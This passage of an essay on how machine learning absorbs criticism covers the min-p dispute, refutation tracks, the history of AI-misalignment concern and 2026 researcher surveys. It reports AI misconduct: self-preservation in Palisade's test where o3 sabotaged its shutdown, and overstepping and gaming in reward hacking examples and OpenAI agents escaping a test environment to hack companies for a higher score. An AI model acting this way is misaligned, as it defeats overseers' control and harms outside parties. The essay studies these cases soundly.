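LeCun argued in Seoul in October 2026 that most information about the physical world is much harder to predict than sequences in programming and mathematics, where he granted that predicting the next word works very well, according to the Chinese outlet IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He said that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. He wants systems that learn physical rules and causes and can predict the results of their actions.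 Marcus had also complained that deep learning did not separate causes from correlations, but LeCun's proposed remedy is still a neural network.

LeCun has made this case freely, and investors have taken it seriously. Constantin (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* that LeCun was raising $1 billion for the company while warning that AI laboratories faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they raised their prices. Less famous researchers have made similar moves. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who began to feel he was hitting a dead end in his eighth year of studying language models. Most respondents to a 2025 poll of AAAI members doubted that scaling alone would produce general intelligence.

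The leading companies have kept building language models, and they can cite results in programming and mathematics that LeCun himself accepts. Their response is closer to reasoned rejection of his criticism than to neglect, at least until world models have comparable results. The dispute is also about which systems will become most capable, so winning it would not make LeCun an ally of those who fear such systems. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded".

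A Turing Award and a long career make it easier to dissent in public. Researchers with neither usually have to criticise the field through individual papers at its conferences.

### What happens to a published mistake

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticized papers, including some of their own, that presented speculation as explanation, failed to show which part of a method produced its gains, used mathematics to impress, or described models with words that suggest human abilities. Conferences absorbed part of this criticism. Since 2021, for instance, NeurIPS has given authors a checklist covering whether their claims match their results and whether they have discussed the limitations. But in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) argue that researchers still claim benefits to society with only benchmark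 scores as evidence, and that nobody holds them to account when the benefits fail to appear. They argue from examples and do not count how often this happens.

A dispute over a 2025 paper shows how such claims can get through peer review. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word and then picks one, partly at random. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker et al., 2025) proposed a rule called min-p, which discards any word whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely word's. If the fraction is one tenth, the cutoff is 6 percent when the most likely word has a probability of 60 percent, and 0.5 percent when it has a probability of 5 percent. The rule therefore leaves more words to choose from when no single word is very likely. The paper reported that min-p produced better and more varied text than existing rules. It was the 18th highest-scoring submission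 to ICLR 2025, and the organisers selected it for a talk.

*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined the evidence for min-p. In the original study, people had rated texts produced with three rules, but the paper reported only two, leaving out a third of the scores. The critics compared min-p with both other rules on quality and variety at three levels of randomness, which gave 12 tests. Min-p did significantly better in five of them at the usual 5 percent threshold. However, 12 independent tests at that threshold have a 46 percent chance of producing at least one false positive even if there are no real differences. After a standard correction for this, only one result remained significant.

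The critics also tested models from four families on a benchmark of school mathematics problems, using about 6,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip. When they tuned each rule equally, min-p generally did no better than the others. The original authors pointed out that most of the models needed a different prompt format, so the critics ran the test again and found that min-p had an advantage on two models.

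The critics were right that the paper had not shown min-p to be consistently better. But their own figures are compatible with a small benefit, because min-p had the higher average score in all 12 comparisons. These comparisons used the same participants, so they are not independent evidence.

The original authors responded by restoring the missing scores, running a new study with human raters and withdrawing a claim that about 50,000 software projects used min-p. Schaeffer (2025) writes in a blog post, also titled *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, that this figure came from searching a code-sharing website for "min-p", and that a reviewer and the official in charge of the paper had both cited it as evidence of the work's impact. But the authors made these changes after peer review had ended, so no reviewer checked the new version.

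### The proposal for a refutations track

In *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used the min-p case as a model of what conferences should publish. Unlike journals, the largest machine learning conferences generally cannot retract or correct a paper after accepting it. Critics therefore turn to blogs and social media, where no independent expert checks their work and the researchers they criticize can wait for attention to fade. A 2014 paper on representing documents as numbers has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has publicly said its results could not be reproduced. Readers would have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet.

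In the proposed track, reviewers would judge whether a critique was correct, substantial and constructive, and the conference would link it to the paper it criticised. Schaeffer and colleagues considered several objections. Conferences already publish some refutations and sometimes reward them, as the award to Athalye and colleagues shows. A special track might also attract petty or hostile submissions. And refutations can be wrong. One group that attacked a defence against adversarial examples later found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims. Schaeffer and colleagues would deal with the last two problems by reviewing submissions strictly and inviting the original authors to take part.

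They admit that they rely partly on anecdotes, because there is little peer-reviewed research on what happens to criticism after publication. Schaeffer's blog post on min-p adds his own story, which suggests the kind of deterrence that Azoulay and colleagues found in biomedicine. Early in his career, he failed to reproduce some prominent results, and he says that people accused him of incompetence and that his adviser removed him from the lab. After he published a refutation in 2022, more than a dozen people told him privately that they had also failed to reproduce the work. If that is typical, the number of published refutations greatly understates how many researchers have found a problem.

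### What the conferences adopted

NeurIPS published the proposal at its 2025 conference, in a new track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a new method. ICML had opened a similar track in 2024. These tracks give general criticism a reviewed and visible place. NeurIPS (2026) gave "Deployment of agentic AI is hurting society" as an example of a suitable topic.

In the first year of the NeurIPS position paper track, about 35 percent of reviewers did not respond, which delayed decisions and caused some authors to miss deadlines elsewhere. Many people also thought the track was biased against technical topics. For 2026, the organisers used the same reviewers as the other tracks and put more weight on evidence and less on whether a paper would start a discussion. They also required authors to do most of the writing themselves but, according to Backlist's *NeurIPS position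 paper track cracks down on AI-generated submissions* (2026), still found heavy use of AI.

NeurIPS adopted a reproducibility track for criticism of particular papers, which is narrower than a refutations track. It announced in *MLRC 2026* that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which the researcher Joelle Pineau launched for ICLR 2018, would become an official track at the December 2026 conference in Sydney. The organisers promised to value a careful failure to reproduce a result as much as a confirmation. They also welcomed studies of whether a result holds in new settings, which covers part of what Schaeffer and colleagues wanted.

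The terms are more restrictive than the announcement suggests. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the track as an experiment. The journal TMLR must first accept a paper, which then appears there rather than in the NeurIPS proceedings. The paper must also concern work published since 2025, which rules out the 2014 paper and most of the other cases that Schaeffer and colleagues list. The call does not provide for linking a critique to the paper it examines. NeurIPS therefore absorbed only part of their proposal. Researchers can present failed reproductions at the conference, but readers of a flawed paper may still never learn that anyone has refuted it.

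### Limits on posting papers

Researchers can also publish without a conference by posting on arXiv, but its rules have become stricter. In late 2025 it began requiring that position papers and review articles in computer science be peer reviewed and accepted by a journal or conference before they could be posted. 404 Media reported that arXiv was reacting to a flood of AI-generated papers, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies".

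arXiv's new rule does not single out critics, but it covers position papers and reviews, which are common forms for criticism of a whole field. Marcus posted his 2018 appraisal on arXiv without going through a journal, and under the new rule he would probably have had to find one first. Critics must now persuade reviewers from the field before their papers can appear on arXiv, where most of that field looks for new work. They can still post on their own websites. The rule is a barrier to publication, but its purpose was to control spam, so calling it suppression would be an overstatement.

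A second rule, from October 2026, limits each person to two submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls it a stopgap response to a rise in monthly submissions from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. Avasthi (2026) objects that volunteer moderators' time now determines how much science people can post, and notes that rejected papers count towards the limit. But few critics write more than two papers a month, and the blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns.

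The position-paper rule and the kind of crowding that Chu and Evans described are therefore the larger obstacles for critics. According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), arXiv received about 42,000 new papers in October, the first month under the cap.

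## How did concern about misaligned AI enter machine learning?

Critics of deep learning's methods could usually point to an existing model that failed in the way they described, but people who worried about misaligned AI could not, because the systems they feared did not exist. Their worry is older than deep learning. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that people who start a machine they cannot easily stop had better be sure its purpose is the one they want. For the next fifty years, most people who developed the idea worked outside the main AI laboratories.

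### Russell's argument

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, had a standing that most of these outsiders lacked. He described the worry in terms of optimisation, the search for the choice that scores highest on some measure, called the objective. Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that when the objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, the result may be very bad: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

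An invented example shows how this happens. A river supplies 10 units of water a day, and a program decides how many units, x, go to a farm. The other 10 − x flow on to a village. The program's objective is the farm's harvest, which grows with x, so its score is x. The people who installed it want both places to have water. A rough measure of what they want is x × (10 − x), which is zero if either place gets nothing and highest, at 25, when each gets 5 units.

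| How far the program can move the gate | x it chooses | Its score | What people wanted, x × (10 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 4 and 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Between 2 and 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| All the way | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The weakest program does almost no harm. As the program gains control, its score rises and the village's water runs out, so anyone who watches only the score will see steady improvement. Adding the village's water supply to the objective would solve this case, but Russell was concerned with systems that act in a world where people care about more things than anyone could list.

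AI Impacts, a research group, reprints the two claims he based the argument on. One is that a system's objective may not match human values, which are very difficult to define. The other is that any sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it complete its task. If the irrigation program predicted that someone would close the gate at noon, it could raise its score by jamming the gate open, even if it had no fear of being switched off.

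The first claim is easy to demonstrate with real programs. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a program that the company had trained to maximize its points in a boat-racing game. The program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Russell cited YouTube's recommendation system, which reportedly steered people towards extreme political views because that kept them watching. This example is weaker because it is hard to separate what the system encouraged from what those viewers already wanted to see.

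### The early reception

AI researchers gave their first organised response before deep learning became dominant. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of AAAI, the field's main scientific society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both became prominent sceptics, but not Hinton, Bengio or LeCun.

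In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman, reported that members doubted that machines would rapidly improve themselves far beyond human intelligence or that people would lose control of them on a large scale. The panel suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were, though it also wanted more research on checking the behaviour of complex systems. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman later recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck members as alarmist. He added that a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently five years after the panel, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. Researchers were therefore sceptical of these risks before deep learning became dominant, and its early successes made some of them less so.

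The argument reached a wide audience through *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and argued that it could have almost any goal. His best-known example is a machine that tries to make as many paperclips as possible and uses up everything people need to live. Bostrom also argued that a misaligned system might behave well while it was weak, then stop doing so once nobody could correct it. Researchers who trusted benchmarks had particular trouble with this claim, since such a system would score well on them until it caused a disaster.

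In March 2015, Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, gave the most famous dismissal of this concern. He said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Ng's analogy holds only if the danger would build up slowly and visibly, leaving time to respond. Bostrom had argued that it might not, and Ng's remark did not address his reasons.

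Other researchers were more receptive. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) turned the AAAI panel's work into a long-running study of AI's effects on society. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Etzioni signed it. The letter was easy to sign because it asked for more research and did not ask anyone to stop or delay anything. Elon Musk then gave $10 million for grants, which paid for some of the first academic projects on the subject.

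In 2016 Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle what experts thought by asking 193 AAAI fellows when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Of the 80 who replied, none said within ten years, 6 said ten to 25 years, 54 said more than 25 years, and 20 said never. Hinton was among the respondents who gave their names. Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline saying that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. One of the fellows he quoted called Bostrom a professional scaremonger.

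Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in the same magazine that the poll had no question about danger. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 30 years and thought it would probably kill everyone would have counted as unworried. They were right, and later surveys of researchers included questions about Russell's argument itself. But the poll did show why so many sensible people put the matter aside. If superintelligence was more than 25 years away, someone choosing a research topic in 2016 could reasonably leave it to others.

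### How "Concrete Problems" translated the worry

Three months before Etzioni's article, machine learning researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley found a way to work on misalignment without predicting when superintelligence would arrive. Their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), was about "accidents", which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design. It described five research problems and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

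| Problem | How the robot could go wrong | Source of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding side effects | It knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster | The objective ignores most of the room |
| Avoiding reward hacking | It earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision | The objective has an easy but useless solution |
| Scalable oversight | It throws away someone's phone, because it cannot ask about every object | People can check its choices only occasionally |
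| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | It learns by trial and error |
| Robustness to distributional shift | It uses habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous | The new setting differs from its training |

Each problem gave researchers something to formalise and test. To prevent side effects, for example, a designer might subtract points whenever a robot changes its surroundings. If the penalty measures how far the surroundings are from their starting state, the robot will also try to stop people from changing anything. The designer could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

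A third approach is to limit how much influence the robot could have. Researchers already had a measure of influence called empowerment, the amount of information that an agent's possible actions can pass to its surroundings. Someone who can either press a button or leave it alone has two options, or log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment. The figure is still 1 bit if the button cuts off power to a million houses, so a penalty on empowerment would hardly discourage the robot from going near it.

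"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" kept Russell's first claim almost intact, since the vase is one of the variables he said an objective might leave out. It gave much less attention to his second claim, calling the question of whether an agent would let people shut it down an interesting problem but not including it among its five. The paper also set superintelligence aside, on the grounds that discussing extreme scenarios could become speculative and imprecise. It described AI as likely to be overwhelmingly beneficial, so its agenda did not require anyone to build less of it.

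Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, connect three of the problems with earlier warnings: side effects with Bostrom's paperclip machine, reward hacking with fears that a system would deceive people to reach its goal, and scalable oversight with the difficulty of supervising something more intelligent than its supervisors. A student could work on all three without accepting the warnings, or even knowing about them. This made the subject respectable and is also a clear case of selective absorption.

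AI safety was an established subject by 2021, though still a small one. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, observed that NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI regularly held workshops and panels on AI safety, but that the subject had no conference of its own. They criticised AI safety researchers for treating alignment as a largely technical matter, to be handled with tools borrowed from game theory, and for paying too little attention to society and history.

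The translation also allowed safety research and scaling to advance together, sometimes through the work of the same people. Amodei went on to lead research at OpenAI while it built GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early large language models, and then co-founded Anthropic. Training on human feedback, which he and colleagues had developed partly as a safety method, helped turn such models into products.

### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

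Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75, and told the *New York Times* that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. In 2015, according to Raffi Khatchadourian in the *New Yorker*, he had already remarked that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. But at the time he thought the problem was decades away, and he said he continued his research because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

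By 2023 Hinton no longer thought that machines more intelligent than people were decades away. He had long assumed that computers would have to become more like brains to become more intelligent, but the new language models made him doubt this. They had perhaps a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in a human brain, yet they held far more general knowledge than any one person. He concluded that back-propagation might be a better way to learn than whatever the brain does.

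Hinton considered another advantage of digital networks even more important. Thousands of copies of one network can train on different data and then combine their weight changes, so that each copy acquires what all of them have learned. People have to share knowledge by talking, which is very slow. He also made an argument close to Russell's second claim, that a system able to set its own intermediate goals would find that more control helps with almost everything.

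Bengio also shortened his estimate of how long human-level AI would take. He had expected decades or even centuries, but after several months of ChatGPT and GPT-4 he thought it might take five to 20 years. He added that a reliable alignment method would not be enough, because someone could deliberately give a powerful system a destructive goal.

In an essay that August, Bengio also tried to explain why he had not reacted sooner to arguments that had been available to him for years. He wrote that researchers want to believe their work is good for the world, and that this makes it painful to consider that it might be harmful. His account is some of the best direct evidence that success can make people slow to hear criticism, since he was describing himself and had little to gain from the admission.

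Two public statements that spring showed how far opinion had moved. In March, Bengio and Russell signed a letter from the Future of Life Institute asking all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but none of the leading laboratories did. In May, Hinton and Bengio joined Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis in signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but did not commit them to any action. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people endorsed the call, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

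### LeCun's answer

LeCun signed neither of the 2023 statements. He considered it premature to regulate language models as a threat to humanity because he thought they were nowhere near human intelligence. He expected engineers to make later systems safe step by step, as they had with jet engines, and saw no reason for anyone to deploy a system they could not control.

LeCun also rejected Russell's second claim. In his view, the wish to dominate comes from human evolution, and intelligence alone does not produce it. The two men had argued about this online in 2019. LeCun wrote that a designer would have to be extremely stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. Russell answered that nobody has to build in a wish to survive, because even a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch. It cannot fetch the coffee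 if it is switched off.

Experiments have since begun to test this disagreement. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave OpenAI's model o3 mathematics problems and warned it that its computer would shut down before it had finished. In 79 of 100 runs, the model sabotaged the shutdown program. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, it still did so in 7 runs. This is closer to what Russell predicted, because no one had asked the model to protect itself and the added instruction did not always work, though LeCun could say that one sentence removed most of the problem. The test was artificial, and the model may have learned this behavior because its training rewarded finished tasks. That would support Russell's explanation, since he never claimed that machines would value survival for its own sake.

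### Did winning make the winners resist?

The three founders reacted differently, which suggests that victory alone does not close people's minds. Hinton and Bengio publicly accepted a grave warning about their own method, and Hinton did so at an age when Planck's principle would have predicted the opposite. Their circumstances may have helped, since Hinton was leaving his employer and Bengio had a secure university post. LeCun did not accept the warning. He worked for Meta at the time, but he has kept his opinion since he left, so his job cannot fully explain it. Three people are too few to support a general rule about winners.

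Hinton and Bengio changed their minds about the danger of AI because of what the machines could do, long after they first encountered the arguments. A method's successes weaken the criticism that it will fail, as Marcus found, but strengthen the criticism that it will become dangerously capable. Hinton and Bengio could accept this second criticism without admitting that deep learning had been a mistake, and in one respect it was flattering to them. A paradigm may therefore be unusually open to the criticism that it works too well, but not necessarily to the criticism that its results are unreliable or unjust.

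### The statements of 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The agents had pursued their score at the expense of things it didn't measure, much as Russell's argument predicts.

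A week later, employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that AI might soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). SiliconANGLE counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei (*AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). In akrolsmir's copy of the list (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), 267 of them withheld their names.

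The statement did not ask for a pause, and The Decoder notes that its signatories disagreed among themselves. They could agree on the obstacle, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that they all slow down, but one that slows down alone falls behind. This explains why people who were building the technology asked a government to help restrain it, and it also let them sign without changing their own work.

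On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that developers must slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Musk, Altman and Hassabis backed the essay within nine hours. Musk wrote that "Dario is right"; he had also signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause.

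On November 30 Amodei published an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Their models would undergo testing and audits.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without restraint. Developers would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help build the next.
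- Government and industry would control the pace of the most advanced AI as a whole.

He still thought a complete stop was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman wrote with co-founder Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

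### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", an industry's use of regulation for its own benefit. He argued that a large laboratory can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluations, especially if it sells a single family of models, but that these costs would be impossible for the many businesses that make small custom models (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). LeCun had accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of much the same thing in 2023.

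Critics of the industry share some of this suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Sacks saw the same conflict of interest but wanted less regulation, while Karpf wanted regulation that the companies did not control.

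Parts of the proposal fit the charge poorly. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, which states could exceed, and that obeying it should not protect companies from being sued for harm. A company that only wanted comfortable rules would be more likely to ask for a federal law that limited what states could require and protected it from lawsuits. Sacks could still be right about fixed costs, and a legislator could address them by exempting small models. However, VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. Neither the costs nor Amodei's motives affect whether the danger is real.

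### What the companies changed

In September Sacks had dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know the campaign was a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt. Whatever his purpose, the dare was a reasonable test of whether the companies meant what they said.

| Company | What its leaders endorsed | What it had done by early December 2026 |
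|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A legal speed limit, with a wait of 60 to 90 days | Adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment; delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks; admitted outside evaluators |
| OpenAI | Shared limits on superintelligence, with proof of safeguards before each new threshold | Paused model training after the July break-ins; put off selling shares to the public in 2026, citing safety work |
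| Google DeepMind | A global agreement that people must always control AI | Joined a voluntary White House accord in September, as its rivals did |

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic used its delay to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. It did this in the same month that its shares began trading, when investors had good reason to want the next model quickly. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory.

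The waiting period is a much smaller concession. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the company's promise to wait 14 days after training a new leading model before using it for research to improve future models. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI needs six more generations to reach a decisive level once it begins to improve itself. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone would add 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because the company could continue the research with its older models. Häggström thinks the only safe course is to stop, and he compares the offer to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

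Amodei called the wait a first small step and said it might grow. Anthropic has partly met Sacks's challenge by accepting some delay before any law or rival required it. But the critics who began this argument wanted developers to show they could control a system before building it, and none of the three companies has made that a condition of continuing. VandeHei and Allen point out that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, so each company can still reverse its changes.

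## What do AI researchers think of safety concerns?

Open letters and essays show only what the people who signed or wrote them think. Surveys also include researchers who have done neither, so they can show whether safety criticism found support across the field or only among its best-known figures. All the large surveys predate the events of 2026, and they record researchers' stated views rather than their behavior.

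### Support for safety research since 2016

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports these surveys of people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or, in 2023, in one leading journal. In 2022, 738 people took part, or 17 percent of those contacted, and in October 2023, 2,778 did, or 15 percent. Many of the questions repeated ones from a smaller 2016 survey. One question was how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it already does.

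| Year | Researchers who answered this question | Share who said "more" or "much more" |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 167 | 49% |
| 2022 | 263 | 68% |
| 2023 | 1,329 | 70% |

The 19-point rise in support for safety research from 2016 to 2022 is probably real, since chance would rarely produce so large a difference between samples of this size. The later two-point rise could easily be noise. The 2022 survey closed in early August, so most of the change came before the release of ChatGPT, Hinton's departure from Google, and the public statements of 2023. Support grew even though deep learning dominated the field throughout those years.

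However, the question defined safety research broadly, as work that mainly aims to reduce the risks of AI systems rather than make them more capable. Its examples included making models easier to interpret, studying how the public could benefit from AI, and long-term existential risk (human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster). In 2023, half the respondents also saw an example about bias, which made no detectable difference to the answers. The 70 percent could therefore include researchers who wanted more work on interpretability but had no concern about superintelligence.

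### Important, but no more valuable to work on now

Respondents also read a summary of Russell's argument and answered questions about the problem it describes. In 2023, 41 percent called it a very important problem, and a further 13 percent called it one of the most important in the field. More than half thought it was harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now.

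The survey did not include a question about researchers' reasons. Timing is one plausible reason, because the combined forecast in 2023 was that machines would not have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task until 2047. Difficulty is another, because in 2023 nobody could test a method for controlling a superintelligent system on a real one, which made the problem a poor puzzle in Kuhn's sense. Either reason would let a researcher accept the criticism, and rate Russell's problem as valuable as any other, while working on something else. That is not suppression or rejection, but if enough people reason this way, a problem that most of the field considers important can still get little attention.

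Researchers were also much more willing to support critics' call for more safety research than the call for developers to hold back, which divided them. Grace and colleagues asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower pace, 27 percent the current one and 39 percent a faster one. The survey took place seven months after an open letter called for a six-month pause.

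In 2023, 55 percent of respondents said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, either to a large extent or almost entirely, compared with 59 percent in 2022. The question did not specify whose concerns it meant. A respondent who had fears of film robots in mind could give this answer and still take Russell seriously, so the figure is poor evidence that researchers dismiss the field's expert critics.

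### Seniority and employer

The 2023 survey offers little support for Planck's view about age, which implies that senior researchers should be less willing to accept that their life's work might be dangerous. Respondents divided 100 percent probability among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task. The median for an "extremely bad" result, such as human extinction, was 5 percent, the same as in 2016 and 2022.

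| Group in 2023 | Share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 58% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56% |
| Started a PhD by 2003 | 55% |
| At least 20 years in their current field | 48% |

Fame made almost no difference to how worried researchers were. Researchers with 20 or more years in their field were somewhat less worried, but nearly half of them still gave a catastrophe at least a 5 percent chance. The survey may not represent the most eminent researchers well, since those with more than 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to take part as the average person contacted.

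The type of employer also seems to matter little. The median was 5 percent among both academics and industry researchers, which does not fit the idea that a company salary stops people from seeing the danger. But industry researchers made up a much smaller share of respondents than of a sample of nonrespondents. Respondents could also answer anonymously, so their answers do not show what they would have felt free to say at work.

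### What worries researchers most

A survey by a team at University College London seemed to give a very different picture. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 people who had posted AI papers on arXiv. In the summer of 2024, they asked people to answer "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, then sorted 3,718 replies into categories, with up to three per reply. Only 3.4 percent of replies mentioned existential risk. The most common categories were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and the impact on jobs (7.1 percent).

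A separate category for alignment and control held another 4.0 percent, which is why Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, cautions that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story". Karanam did most of the sorting, which required judgment. For instance, a reply about the eventual disempowerment of humans went under "disempowerment", and one saying that the field was not ready for human-level AI went under "safety". Together with existential risk, alignment and "advanced AI", those two categories make up at most 12 percent, because some replies may appear in more than one category. That is still a small minority, though no single category was larger than 10.6 percent.

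Both surveys can be right because they asked about different things. Imagine 100 researchers who take part in both.

| Number of researchers | Chance they give to extinction or a similar disaster | What they name as their greatest worry |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1% | Misinformation |
| 55 | 5% | Malicious use |
| 3 | 30% | Extinction |

In the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, and 58 percent gave at least that. In the London survey, only about 3 percent named extinction as their greatest worry. A journalist could accurately report either that most researchers see a real risk of catastrophe or that hardly any worry about it most.

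Actual survey answers from 2023 fit this explanation. AI Impacts also asked how much concern 11 possible developments deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information came first, and 86 percent of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful system with the wrong goals ranked seventh by the share who chose "extreme" concern. The two groups of researchers seem to have had similar priorities.

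The 5 percent estimate of extinction risk is still hard to reconcile with ranking misinformation as the top worry. Taken literally, a 5 percent chance of extinction means an expected 400 million or so deaths in a world of eight billion people. Someone who believed that and ranked worries by expected harm would be unlikely to put misinformation first. Many researchers may rank worries by how likely they are, or by what they can do about them. They may also hold the 5 percent estimate only loosely, having given a number because someone asked for one.

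### The dispute over methods

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the design of the AI Impacts survey undermines its findings. They write that the survey treated researchers as if their expertise let them see the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and divided the respondents are. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, and that asking about the chance of extinction leaves no room to describe risk in other terms. The press had made matters worse with headlines in January 2024 which, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, announced that researchers saw a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

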